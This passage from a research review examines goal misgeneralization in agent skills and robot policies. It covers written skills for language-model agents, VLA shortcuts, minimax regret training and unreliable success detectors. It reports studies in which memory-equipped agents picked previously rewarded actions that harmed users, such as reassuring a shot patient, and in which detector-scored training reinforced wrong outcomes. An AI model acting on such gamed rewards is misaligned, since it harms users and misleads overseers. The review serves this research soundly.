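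Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose that many of these people still wanted the snack, since nobody was going to make them eat it straight away and they could save it for later. Their experiment, with 107 students, used money instead and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. The amount of training again made no difference, but this time most participants behaved in a goal-directed way. Habit-like responses were more common among those for whom the devaluation had been less effective and those who had misunderstood the instructions. They also reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies and found the same link between habit-like responses and less effective devaluation.

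Their results are good evidence against the claim that this task creates habits in a day, but not against human habits in general. The researchers expect habits to appear more readily when people have little time to think. Even then, the choice of test matters. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* found that a devaluation test and a test that changed the correct responses gave different results. Changing a robot's task calls for the same caution. If the robot keeps pouring oil after someone asks for a boiled egg, testers should check that the new request reached the planner before concluding that the planner has the wrong goal.

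Insensitivity to devaluation doesn't always come from long practice. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats pressed a lever less for a devalued outcome after 16 training sessions but not after 31, as the usual account of habits predicts. However, rats with only two or eight sessions were also insensitive. The devaluation test alone didn't distinguish the early insensitivity from the late kind, but the experimenters could tell them apart by offering the rats an unfamiliar lever alongside the trained one.

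## Stored procedures in language-model agents

A software agent can store a procedure as text. The agent's language model works through a task by repeatedly calling a tool, such as a command line, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Everything the model reads is its context. An agent skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code or reference files, that the agent can load into the context when a task seems to match. The skill's name and a short description are in the context from the start, and the body usually loads only when the agent calls the skill. A written version of the faulty kitchen skill might have the description "Use when a recipe needs oil" and the instruction "Take the bottle to the left of the stove".

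People write some of these skills, and language models write others from records of earlier runs. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, gave a model such records and asked for a skill that listed when to use it, the steps, common failures and a final check. They told the model to make the skill general enough for similar tasks and to leave out file paths and data from the original task. Generalizing makes a skill reusable, but it can remove the detail that showed where the procedure works. The same could happen in Silver and colleagues' system, which dropped facts about objects that a robot skill didn't change.

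As Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, calling an agent skill only returns the recipe. The model that made the plan then carries out each step itself, unlike when it calls an option.

### Old tasks and new ones

Jiang, Huang and colleagues compared 528 sets of three runs on command-line and office tasks. In each set, an agent attempted the same task with no help, with cleaned-up records of earlier runs, and with a skill written from those records. The agent succeeded 59.1% of the time with no help, 55.9% with the records and 61.9% with the skill. The skills' lead over the records is probably real, but their lead over no help could be due to chance. A language model compared the runs and classified 65.7% of the skills as helping by providing a usable procedure, and only 4.5% as helping by supplying missing knowledge.

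The agents used each skill on the task it came from. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested stored rules and summaries on new tasks from the same benchmarks. In seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents did better with records of earlier runs than with rules and summaries drawn from them. The two studies differ in other ways too, but one would expect this pattern if a written procedure records the steps without the conditions that made them work.

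### Tasks gained and tasks broken

An average success rate can hide the tasks that an agent fails only when it uses skills. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) counts these tasks separately. Tank and Nama tested three agents, built on MiniMax-M2.7, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks. Each agent attempted every task once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries, for 5,832 runs in total. The libraries came from skill creators made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Tank and Nama's own company, Sentient Labs. The paper does not rank the three.

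The libraries turned 553 failures into passes and 324 passes into failures. These totals count each agent and library separately, so the same task can be counted more than once. Only three of the 18 comparisons showed a clear net improvement after correction for multiple comparisons, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets.

Because Tank and Nama ran each condition only once, some of the 324 broken tasks may not have been caused by skills. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task and a skill has no effect, a pair of runs will still show a broken task 25% of the time and a gained task 25% of the time. One lucky pass without skills can also count as three broken tasks, one for each library. Another 32 of the 324 came from the spreadsheet grader, which could not evaluate some correct formulas.

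Tank and Nama propose three mechanisms for the real losses. In one, grounding displacement, following a skill's procedure leads the agent to misread inputs it would otherwise read correctly. For example, an agent had to find the difference in public-works spending between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, it read the figures as 549 and 407 million dollars and correctly answered 142. With skills for navigating the documents, it misread 549 as 949, subtracted correctly and answered 542.

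In verification displacement, the procedure replaces or suppresses a check the agent would otherwise have made on its answer. For example, an agent with a skill reported a change of −4.816% when the question asked for the absolute change. The two mechanisms can be hard to separate. Tank and Nama use this example to illustrate an unchecked answer, but they classified it under grounding.

In the third mechanism, skill-description osmosis, the skill descriptions in the context change the agent's behaviour even though it never opens a skill. On a question about customs duties, an agent correctly answered 37.708% without skills, but answered 38.757% with each of the three libraries, without opening any of them. Some of the descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs".

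One of the researchers used records of the runs to classify the causes of all 81 broken tasks on the Treasury questions. Grounding displacement accounted for 59, osmosis for 14, and a mixture of grounding and verification for 3. The other 5 had no clear cause. Nobody repeated the classification independently or removed a passage from a skill to see whether the error went away. Without such checks, even the three identical wrong answers in the customs example don't establish that skills caused the error, because Tank and Nama compared all three with the same single run without skills. If that run was unusual, the agent might have answered 38.757% on a second try without skills.

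### Relevant skills with the wrong details

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, looked for failures by comparing runs of the same task under different skills. They used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 and tested the skills that came with two benchmarks along with similar public ones. A case counted as a functional failure if the run with one skill failed but a run with another skill, or with none, passed. After discarding doubtful and duplicate cases, they had 125.

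| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent implemented a required element incorrectly | 46 |
| The agent left out a required element | 36 |
| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| The skill led to an unsuitable software environment | 13 |
| The skill's procedure took too long to finish | 4 |
| The skill did not apply to the task | 2 |

Dong and colleagues group the 46, 36 and 4 as 86 faults in implementing the task. Only two failures came from a skill that plainly didn't belong, so most of the harmful skills looked relevant. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, it divided exports minus imports by GDP but did not multiply by 100. In another task, a program needed adjustable settings for searching documents and for the language model it used. The skill's example showed only the search settings, and the agent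 left out the model settings.

These cases can't show how often skills do harm, because Dong and colleagues searched for failures. In addition, 87 of the 125 cases compare one skill with another. When the same failure also appeared in a comparison with no skill, the researchers kept only the no-skill comparison, so the agent would probably have failed most of the 87 tasks without a skill too. Those 87 cases therefore show only that one skill was worse than another.

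### Finding a skill and moving it to another agent

Loading the wrong skill seems to matter less than one might expect. Jiang, Huang and colleagues put each task's designated skills in a pool with unrelated or similar ones and let agents choose which to open. As the pool grew from 5 skills to 100, the designated skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of those opened, on average, but the success rate changed only from 36.4% to 39.3%. The agents often opened the right skill along with many others, some of which may have helped. Skills may also have made little difference to these tasks. The experiment can't rule this out because even the smallest pool contained five skills.

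Similar skills are much harder to tell apart than unrelated ones. In a separate test, an automatic search picked one skill from a pool of 100 by comparing each skill's description with the task. It chose the designated skill 93.2% of the time when the alternatives were very different, but only 53.4% when they were similar. A short description can match the task's topic without showing which of two related procedures fits the task.

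Jiang, Huang and colleagues also designed a test of transfer between agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. They wrote skills from runs in OpenAI's Codex and loaded them into Google's Gemini CLI. Other studies give exact figures for such moves:

- In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), an agent called Hermes succeeded 37.2% of the time without skills. Skills from the paper's own system raised this to 51.9%, and skills from Claude Code raised it to 46.0%, but skills from Codex left it at 37.0%.
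- *SkillGen* (2026) reports 120 comparisons in which one model used a skill made with another. About 30% scored below the same model without a skill. The other 70% include skills that the system had already withdrawn, which could do neither good nor harm.
- In *SkillOpt* (2026), every transfer to a new model, framework or benchmark scored above the baseline without skills.

A written skill keeps the same text when it moves between models, but its effect depends on the model using it, even for the same task. A trained skill keeps the same policy when it moves, although a new robot body could change the result.

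### Comparison with trained skills

In both kinds of skill, a procedure that worked in its original cases can end up with a label that covers more than those cases. For example, "Use when a recipe needs oil" applies to kitchens that no earlier run included. An agent that relies on this label has the same problem as a planner that relies on a declared effect.

But people can read a written skill and check it. Anyone who reads "take the bottle to the left of the stove" can see that the instruction will fail if someone moves the oil, whereas the same shortcut in a trained network is hidden among its parameters. Omissions are harder to spot. The example that showed only search settings would look complete to anyone who didn't compare it with the task.

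The planning model can make that comparison itself, because its context contains the task, the procedure and the inputs. It could detect that the bottle on the left is labelled "vinegar" and ignore the instruction. If it follows the instruction anyway, its own judgement is partly at fault. The fault is easier to locate in a robot, because the planner usually has no access to the inner workings of the robot's skills.

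This difference largely disappears when a subagent runs the skill. A subagent is a separate instance of a model, with its own context, that carries out the procedure and returns only its final answer. Piriyakulkij and colleagues compare this arrangement to an option. A description of the required input corresponds to the initiation set, the instructions to the policy, and a description of the output to the termination condition. When skills included these input and output descriptions, agents did better on 64 benchmark tasks with subagents than with loaded skills. The drawback is that the main model no longer has access to the intermediate steps.

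A written skill also has no trained policy of its own, but the model that reads it may have learned how to use skills. *SKT* (2026) trained a model on runs with skills in one framework and tested it in another, where it improved about half as much as it would have if trained there. A tendency to follow skills too closely could be learned in the same way, though this is an inference.

### Misgeneralized goals and bad instructions

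Shah and colleagues' condition for goal misgeneralization is that the system could achieve the intended goal. This is easier to check for a language-model agent than for a robot arm. An agent that solves a task without a stored skill has shown that it can achieve the goal, unless it was lucky. The table classifies the failures described above.

| Failure | Closest description | Reason |
|---|---|---|
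| Navigation skill leads to 949 instead of 549 | Goal misgeneralization | The search may have worked for other questions, and the subtraction is correct |
| Files go in the project's usual folder instead of the requested one | Goal misgeneralization | The two places often coincide, and the files themselves are plausible |
| Ratio instead of a percentage | Could be either | It depends on whether the skill's original tasks called for ratios |
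| Example omits a required setting | Bad instructions | The agent follows an incomplete example |
| Recommended software does not run | Bad instructions | The agent can't carry out the procedure |
| Unopened description changes the answer | Neither | No procedure ran, and an option has no effect unless the planner calls it |

Even the first case is uncertain, because a skill that never worked can't have misgeneralized. Anthropic's skill creator, which produced the skills in that case, kept a skill only if it improved a test run. OpenAI's skill creator did not measure the effects of its skills. The broken tasks were also not new in the usual sense, because Tank and Nama's system wrote the skills from an agent's failures and then reran the same set of tasks. Tasks that the agent had already solved contributed little to the skills, so the writing process did little to ensure that the agent could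 still solve them.

Bad feedback can also produce bad instructions. Jiang, Huang and colleagues sometimes hid from the skill writer which runs had succeeded. When the writer was given three successful runs and two failed ones, hiding the outcomes lowered Gemini CLI's success rate on one benchmark from 74.6% to 40.0%, below the 50.0% it achieved without a skill. On another benchmark, hiding the outcomes raised the success rate from 54.6% to 63.9%.

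The closest parallel to goal misgeneralization comes from agents that store past cases instead of instructions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave a model a memory of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose an action that had earned good feedback before but now harmed the user or the business. They made no such mistakes without the memories.

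Shao and colleagues call all of this reward hacking, but their examples differ. A customer-service agent that has seen refunds earn high ratings may offer one to a customer who didn't ask. That customer would probably give a high rating too, so the feedback is at fault. In a medical example, a user had been shot, and the model offered reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. Earlier patients may have been right to rate such advice highly, but this patient would not rate it highly, so the case is much closer to goal misgeneralization. Since the researchers designed the memories to create these conflicts, the 60% figure is weak evidence of how often they arise in ordinary use.

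Wang and colleagues describe a cycle in which a mistaken stored rule influences a run, the record of that run goes into memory, and the model later draws the same rule from the record. They found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account but don't prove it. If the account is right, deleting the original rule would leave behind both the records it shaped and any new rules drawn from them. In *Bad Habits*, an agent's behaviour similarly helps create the correlations that mislead it.

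## Ways to prevent or contain the error

If a written skill for fetching oil contains the instruction to take the bottle left of the stove, someone can correct that instruction. A trained skill with the same fault has no written instruction to correct, but developers can change its training, change how it computes its movements, correct the planner's information about it, or check its results. Only the first two can make the skill fetch the oil. The other two limit the damage without changing the skill.

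### Training for the largest regret

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so a skill can keep its proxy if the situations that expose it are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a different objective. The regret of a policy π in a situation θ is the gap between the best value any policy could achieve there and the value π achieves:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), taking the maximum over all policies π′

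Minimax regret training searches for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose the oil and vinegar are swapped in 1% of the training kitchens, and a perfect skill would earn a reward of 1 in every kitchen.

| Skill | Reward, usual kitchens | Reward, swapped kitchens | Average reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the left bottle | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Looks for oil but sometimes drops it | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

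Choosing by average reward selects the first skill, while choosing by minimax regret selects the second. Making the swapped kitchens ten times rarer would increase the first skill's lead in average reward but wouldn't change either skill's maximum regret.

A policy that can observe everything relevant could do the best possible thing in every situation, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. If training comes within ε of that, the policy's regret is at most ε in each situation, so its average regret is at most ε in any mixture of those situations, including one where every bottle has moved. If the two bottles look identical, no policy can always pick the right one, and the bound has to include that unavoidable regret.

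Maximizing the lowest reward would not work as well as minimax regret training. In a kitchen with no oil, every skill earns nothing, so the lowest reward stays at zero whatever the skill does in other kitchens. Regret in that kitchen is also zero, so the kitchen need not affect minimax regret training.

Real training can't search every situation for the worst one. The researchers used two existing methods that store mazes where the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on them. The simpler method can only reuse mazes it has already drawn at random, while the other, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of them. Both need an estimate of the best possible score in each maze to calculate regret. One version used the highest score the agent had achieved there, and another calculated the true maximum with a maze-solving program.

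The tests varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 0.001% to 10%. When the cheese usually lay in the corner, agents given ordinary training needed a share of about 10% to learn to seek the cheese. Agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned to do so at 1%, and with some methods at lower shares. ACCEL with the maze-solving program was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero. When it used estimated maximums instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests. High scores are hard to reach by luck in a maze with few chests, so the highest score on record was probably below the true maximum and made the regret look too small.

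The store can only contain distinguishing mazes if something produces them. ACCEL's standard edits never turned an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one, but when the researchers allowed such edits, the method could prevent the failure even if the original mazes included none. The reward must also be right in these unusual cases. In the kitchen example, developers would need a simulator or test kitchen where the bottles change places, and a reward that distinguishes oil from vinegar. Developers who have both may not need minimax regret, since they could include more swapped kitchens instead. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to greatly reduce the failure. The advantage of minimax regret is that nobody has to know in advance which situations to add. However, it requires extra simulated runs just to measure regret, and it can't be applied directly to a VLA that learns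 from demonstrations without a reward.

### Changing the instruction in an unchanged scene

For skills learned from demonstrations, developers can pair a recorded scene with a different instruction, so that the scene alone no longer reveals the task. However, nobody recorded the correct movement for the new instruction. *CAST* (2025) added such counterfactual labels to robot data and reports a 27% improvement in following navigation instructions over the same model without them.

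Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, borrow the missing movement from another demonstration. Their robot had to put a coloured cube on a coloured plate. The demonstrations covered only the four pairings where the colours matched, such as yellow on yellow and green on green. To train "yellow cube on the green plate", their method, CRAFT, proceeds as follows:

1. It takes a recorded image from a yellow-on-yellow demonstration and substitutes the new instruction.
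2. The network computes a "skill representation" from both, which should express what the robot has to do now. If the cube is already in the gripper, that is placing it on the green plate.
3. CRAFT finds a demonstration in which the robot really did place a cube on the green plate, and takes from it a "state representation", computed from the images alone.
4. It combines the two representations and trains the network to predict the movement in that second demonstration.

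This trains the network to interpret the new instruction without copying a movement into a scene where it doesn't fit. The results for π0.5 include harder tasks in which the robot also had to press a coloured button.

| Training method | Demonstrated pairings | New pairings | New combinations with a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0% | 8.4% | 0.7% |
| Train on single steps, then run them in order | 100.0% | 25.7% | 5.8% |
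| CRAFT | 99.0% | 84.2% | 62.6% |

The middle row is close to what a planner does, and it shows that dividing a task into the right sequence of commands helps little if each command still triggers a familiar behaviour. The result of ordinary fine-tuning depends partly on the method used. A lighter method that changed fewer of π0.5's parameters reached 46.3% on the new pairings. On a real robot, CRAFT raised success on new pairings from 9 to 43 of 60 trials, while success on the demonstrated pairings was 19 of 20 with or without it.

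CRAFT needs labels for which skill the robot is using at each moment, which Yang and colleagues obtained from a vision-language model. Every skill must also appear in the demonstrations, and the order of the steps must stay the same. Lian and colleagues' method needs no such labels. They add 64 learned tokens to the network and generate movements only from the information those tokens gather. Training rewards the network when the tokens help identify the instruction beyond what the scene already reveals. This raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5% with no new data and no extra computation when the robot is running.

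Changing the instructions counters the scene shortcut, but a robot can still follow every changed instruction by remembering where each object usually stands. Even in LIBERO's Goal suite, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, four of the six VLAs that Zhang and colleagues tested relied on remembered positions. When objects were moved by more than 30 cm, none of these four reached them in any of its 100 attempts. The training data must also include moved objects to remove this instruction shortcut.

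### Separating two effects of an instruction

A skill may not need retraining if the network is already capable of better behavior than it displays. In the masking experiments on π0.5, the instruction helped the arm locate a moved object through the grounding pathway, but drew the arm back to the object's old place through the direct pathway. Pathway-separated guidance strengthens the grounding pathway's effect and removes the direct pathway's effect while the network is generating a movement.

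At each step the network predicts a velocity v, the direction in which to change the movement. The method computes this prediction again with one connection masked at a time:

v_g = v − v(main-camera image can't read the object names)

v_d = v − v(actions can't read the instruction directly)

Each difference measures what one pathway contributes. The method then replaces v with

ṽ = v + a · v_g − b · v_d

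Zhang and colleagues set a = 5 and b = 1, which subtracts the whole direct effect and adds the grounding effect five more times. An earlier method, from *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), instead amplifies the difference between the predictions with and without the instruction. The table compares the two methods on π0.5. The first two rows are for LIBERO's Object suite with the requested object moved.

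| Result | Unmodified | Whole instruction amplified | Pathways separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the moved object | 22.0% | 26.6% | 52.6% |
| Completed the task | 16.6% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Completed the original LIBERO tasks | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |

Amplifying the whole instruction also amplifies the memory of where the object used to be. For the alphabet soup, this reduced successful reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the arm's first grasps landed on the butter, which was now in the soup's old place. But in Yang and colleagues' cube task, where objects had new pairings, a version of the same method raised π0.5's success rate to 66.5%. A remedy for one shortcut can therefore reinforce the other, so it matters which one a skill has.

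Separating the pathways requires no training, and nobody has to tell the robot where the object is. But it requires an extra pass over the images and instruction for each short sequence of movements, and three velocity predictions at every step instead of one. Zhang and colleagues chose a and b on some of the same tasks and starting positions that they later used for evaluation, so the results may be slightly inflated. The robot still failed to reach almost half of the moved objects. The method can only amplify an ability that the network already has, so it did not help with the barbecue sauce and would have little to amplify in π0.

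### Making the skill use the planned endpoint

When the planner supplies a position, the skill has to take it into account. Xie and colleagues found that their executor ignored planned endpoints, and that feeding the endpoint into every layer made things much worse. In the demonstrations, the distance from the arm's current position to the endpoint is roughly the sum of the movements the executor must learn to predict. If the endpoint is 30 cm to the right and the movement takes ten steps, moving 3 cm right at each step is nearly correct. The executor can therefore do well in training by dividing up the distance without using the images, which Xie and colleagues call the displacement-integrator shortcut. During a real task, the arm then cannot correct for an endpoint that is slightly off.

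Normalized goal modulation still sends the endpoint to every layer, as a displacement scaled by how much each coordinate usually varies, but it makes the shortcut harder to learn. The setting that each layer receives is

φ(t) + g(t) · r, where g(t) = (t − 0.2) / 0.3, limited to between 0 and 1

Here r carries the endpoint, φ(t) is the layer's usual setting, and t falls from 1 to 0 as the executor turns noise into a finished movement. The endpoint has full influence while the movement is still rough and none during the final refinement, which must rely more on the images. In training, the researchers also added random errors to the endpoint and withheld it 15% of the time, so dividing up the distance no longer gave the right answer.

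Success on LIBERO-Long rose from 91.0% to 96.2%, and the average over four suites rose from 95.85% to 98.45%. The executor kept 82% of its earlier response to changes in the camera image, compared with 27% when the endpoint had unrestricted influence. On a real two-armed robot, successes rose from 46 to 51 of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The method requires retraining, and Xie and colleagues tried it on only one design. It also relies more on the planner being right, because an endpoint at the oil's old position will now pull the arm there more strongly.

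### Telling the planner what the skill really does

If developers can't repair a skill, they can run it in situations where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the wrong one would have different results, record what it actually does, and give the planner that record. Jiang and colleagues' test is a convenient template. The tester leaves a scene unchanged and requests each of the other visible objects in turn. This alone would miss some instruction shortcuts, so the tester should also swap the objects' positions.

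How useful the record is depends on how detailed it is and on what else the planner can do. The delivery robot from earlier can either fetch the bottle itself or ask a person for the oil. Suppose that asking never gets it vinegar.

| What the planner believes about fetching | What it does | Oil delivered | Vinegar delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works 85.7% of the time everywhere | Always fetches | 68.6% | 17.1% |
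| Works 68.6% of the time on average | Always asks | 75.0% | 0% |
| Works only in the usual layout | Asks only in swapped homes | 83.6% | 0% |
| Works only in the usual layout, but nobody is there to ask | Stops in swapped homes | 68.6% | 0% |

If the planner has a correct belief but no other way to get the oil, it can avoid delivering the wrong item but can't deliver the oil. The other way can be a second skill or a different kind of command to the same skill, such as the directions and coordinates that made the screw task work. The last two rows also apply only if the planner can tell which layout it faces, so some part of the system must be able to distinguish oil from vinegar even though the skill doesn't.

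Some evidence suggests that such records help in practice. On a real robot sorting fruit onto plates, Hu and colleagues' best system placed 12 of 15 correctly, compared with 9 for a simpler planner and 3 for the VLA alone. The best system combined several improvements, including a camera-based success detector, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Checking the intended outcome

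A useful check tests for the outcome the plan needs, such as a bottle of oil in the gripper. Scanning the bottle's barcode would be a good check, because the barcode doesn't depend on where the bottle stood.

Many robots rely on a learned detector instead. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested one on a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one. The detector came from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores images of a robot against a written instruction. The detector approved 73% of the successful runs and 89% of the runs that opened the wrong drawer. If a detector with these rates checked the delivery robot's bottles once, oil deliveries would fall from 68.6% to 50.1%, and vinegar deliveries only from 17.1% to 15.2%. Vinegar would therefore make up a larger share of the deliveries than without the check.

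Ordinary accuracy figures hid the problem. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most failures were runs in which the robot achieved little, and those are easy to recognize. Wrong drawers made up about 17% of the failures, so the figure splits roughly as

0.85 ≈ 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91

Against a wrong drawer, then, the success scored higher only 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

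A detector that learned from the same data as the skill is especially likely to approve the skill's mistakes. In the training kitchen, every success shows the gripper holding the left bottle, and the failures show an empty gripper or a bottle on the floor. The rule "holding the left bottle" separates the two perfectly, and nothing in the data favours a rule based on the label. Training the detector separately does not guarantee that it will catch these mistakes. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that had opened the middle one. They conclude that it recognizes the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction means. *Robometer* (2026) had reported that a competing model, RoboReward, often gave high rewards for the wrong task.

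A detector's mistakes can affect the skill through training. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) describes how an episode that a detector wrongly approves enters the training data as a good example. Luo and colleagues measured what happens when the detector's score is used as the reward.

| Reward used in training | Change in successes | Change in wrong drawers |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's score | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
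| Simulator's record of the drawer | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer's score after resetting other objects | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have thought the first kind of training was working. It replaced low-scoring failures with any outcome that scored better. Before training, opening the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average, close to the 0.64 for a success and well above the 0.32 for all runs. After such training, opening the wrong drawer would no longer be a clear case of goal misgeneralization, because the feedback would have rewarded it.

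The repair in the third row needs no human labels. After each simulated run, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, redraws the scene and has Robometer score the result. The wrong drawer then appears as it stood at the start, so opening it no longer looks like progress. Before training, runs that opened the wrong drawer averaged 0.19 on this score, compared with 0.27 for all runs. On a physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the ordinary score. The method improves training, but it can't serve as the final check because a real kitchen can't be reset this way.

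A better detector has to learn from near misses. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) creates them by editing recorded scenes. It leaves the robot's pose unchanged, puts a different object where the gripper is about to close, and moves the requested object elsewhere. Before trusting any detector, developers can run the skill a few hundred times, label the results by hand, and check how the detector scores runs in which the skill chose the wrong object. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 runs for this test, compared with 5,040 for one round of training. The test correctly predicted whether training would increase wrong-object failures in all nine of their studies, although two of those predictions were made after the training. Some runs have to include wrong choices, so the layout must give the skill a chance to make them.

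### When the planner's own goal is wrong

Suppose the planner specifies oil in the pan when someone has ordered a boiled egg. Repairing the fetching skill then makes the unwanted result more likely, in line with Ngo and colleagues' argument about better predictions. An accurate record of the skill's effects also makes it more likely, because it helps the planner find another way to get the oil. Each step passes checks on individual skills because the robot is doing exactly what the planner specified. Rejecting unreachable targets doesn't help either, because the robot can easily put oil in the pan.

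Making a skill follow the plan more closely also removes a possible safeguard. If a planner had sent the arm to the wrong place, Xie and colleagues' original executor might still have acted correctly, because it worked from the images and the person's instruction. The improved executor would be more likely to go to the wrong place, though the experiments erased endpoints and did not test misleading ones.

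Two of the remedies can still help if developers apply them to the planner. Training it on orders for both boiled and fried eggs in the same kitchen would expose the proxy, and minimax regret training could make such orders more frequent if the reward depends on the dish. An outcome check can also help if it compares the result with the person's order rather than the planner's list of subgoals. For a boiled egg, the check would require an egg in water and reject a pan of oil, even if the robot had poured the oil correctly.
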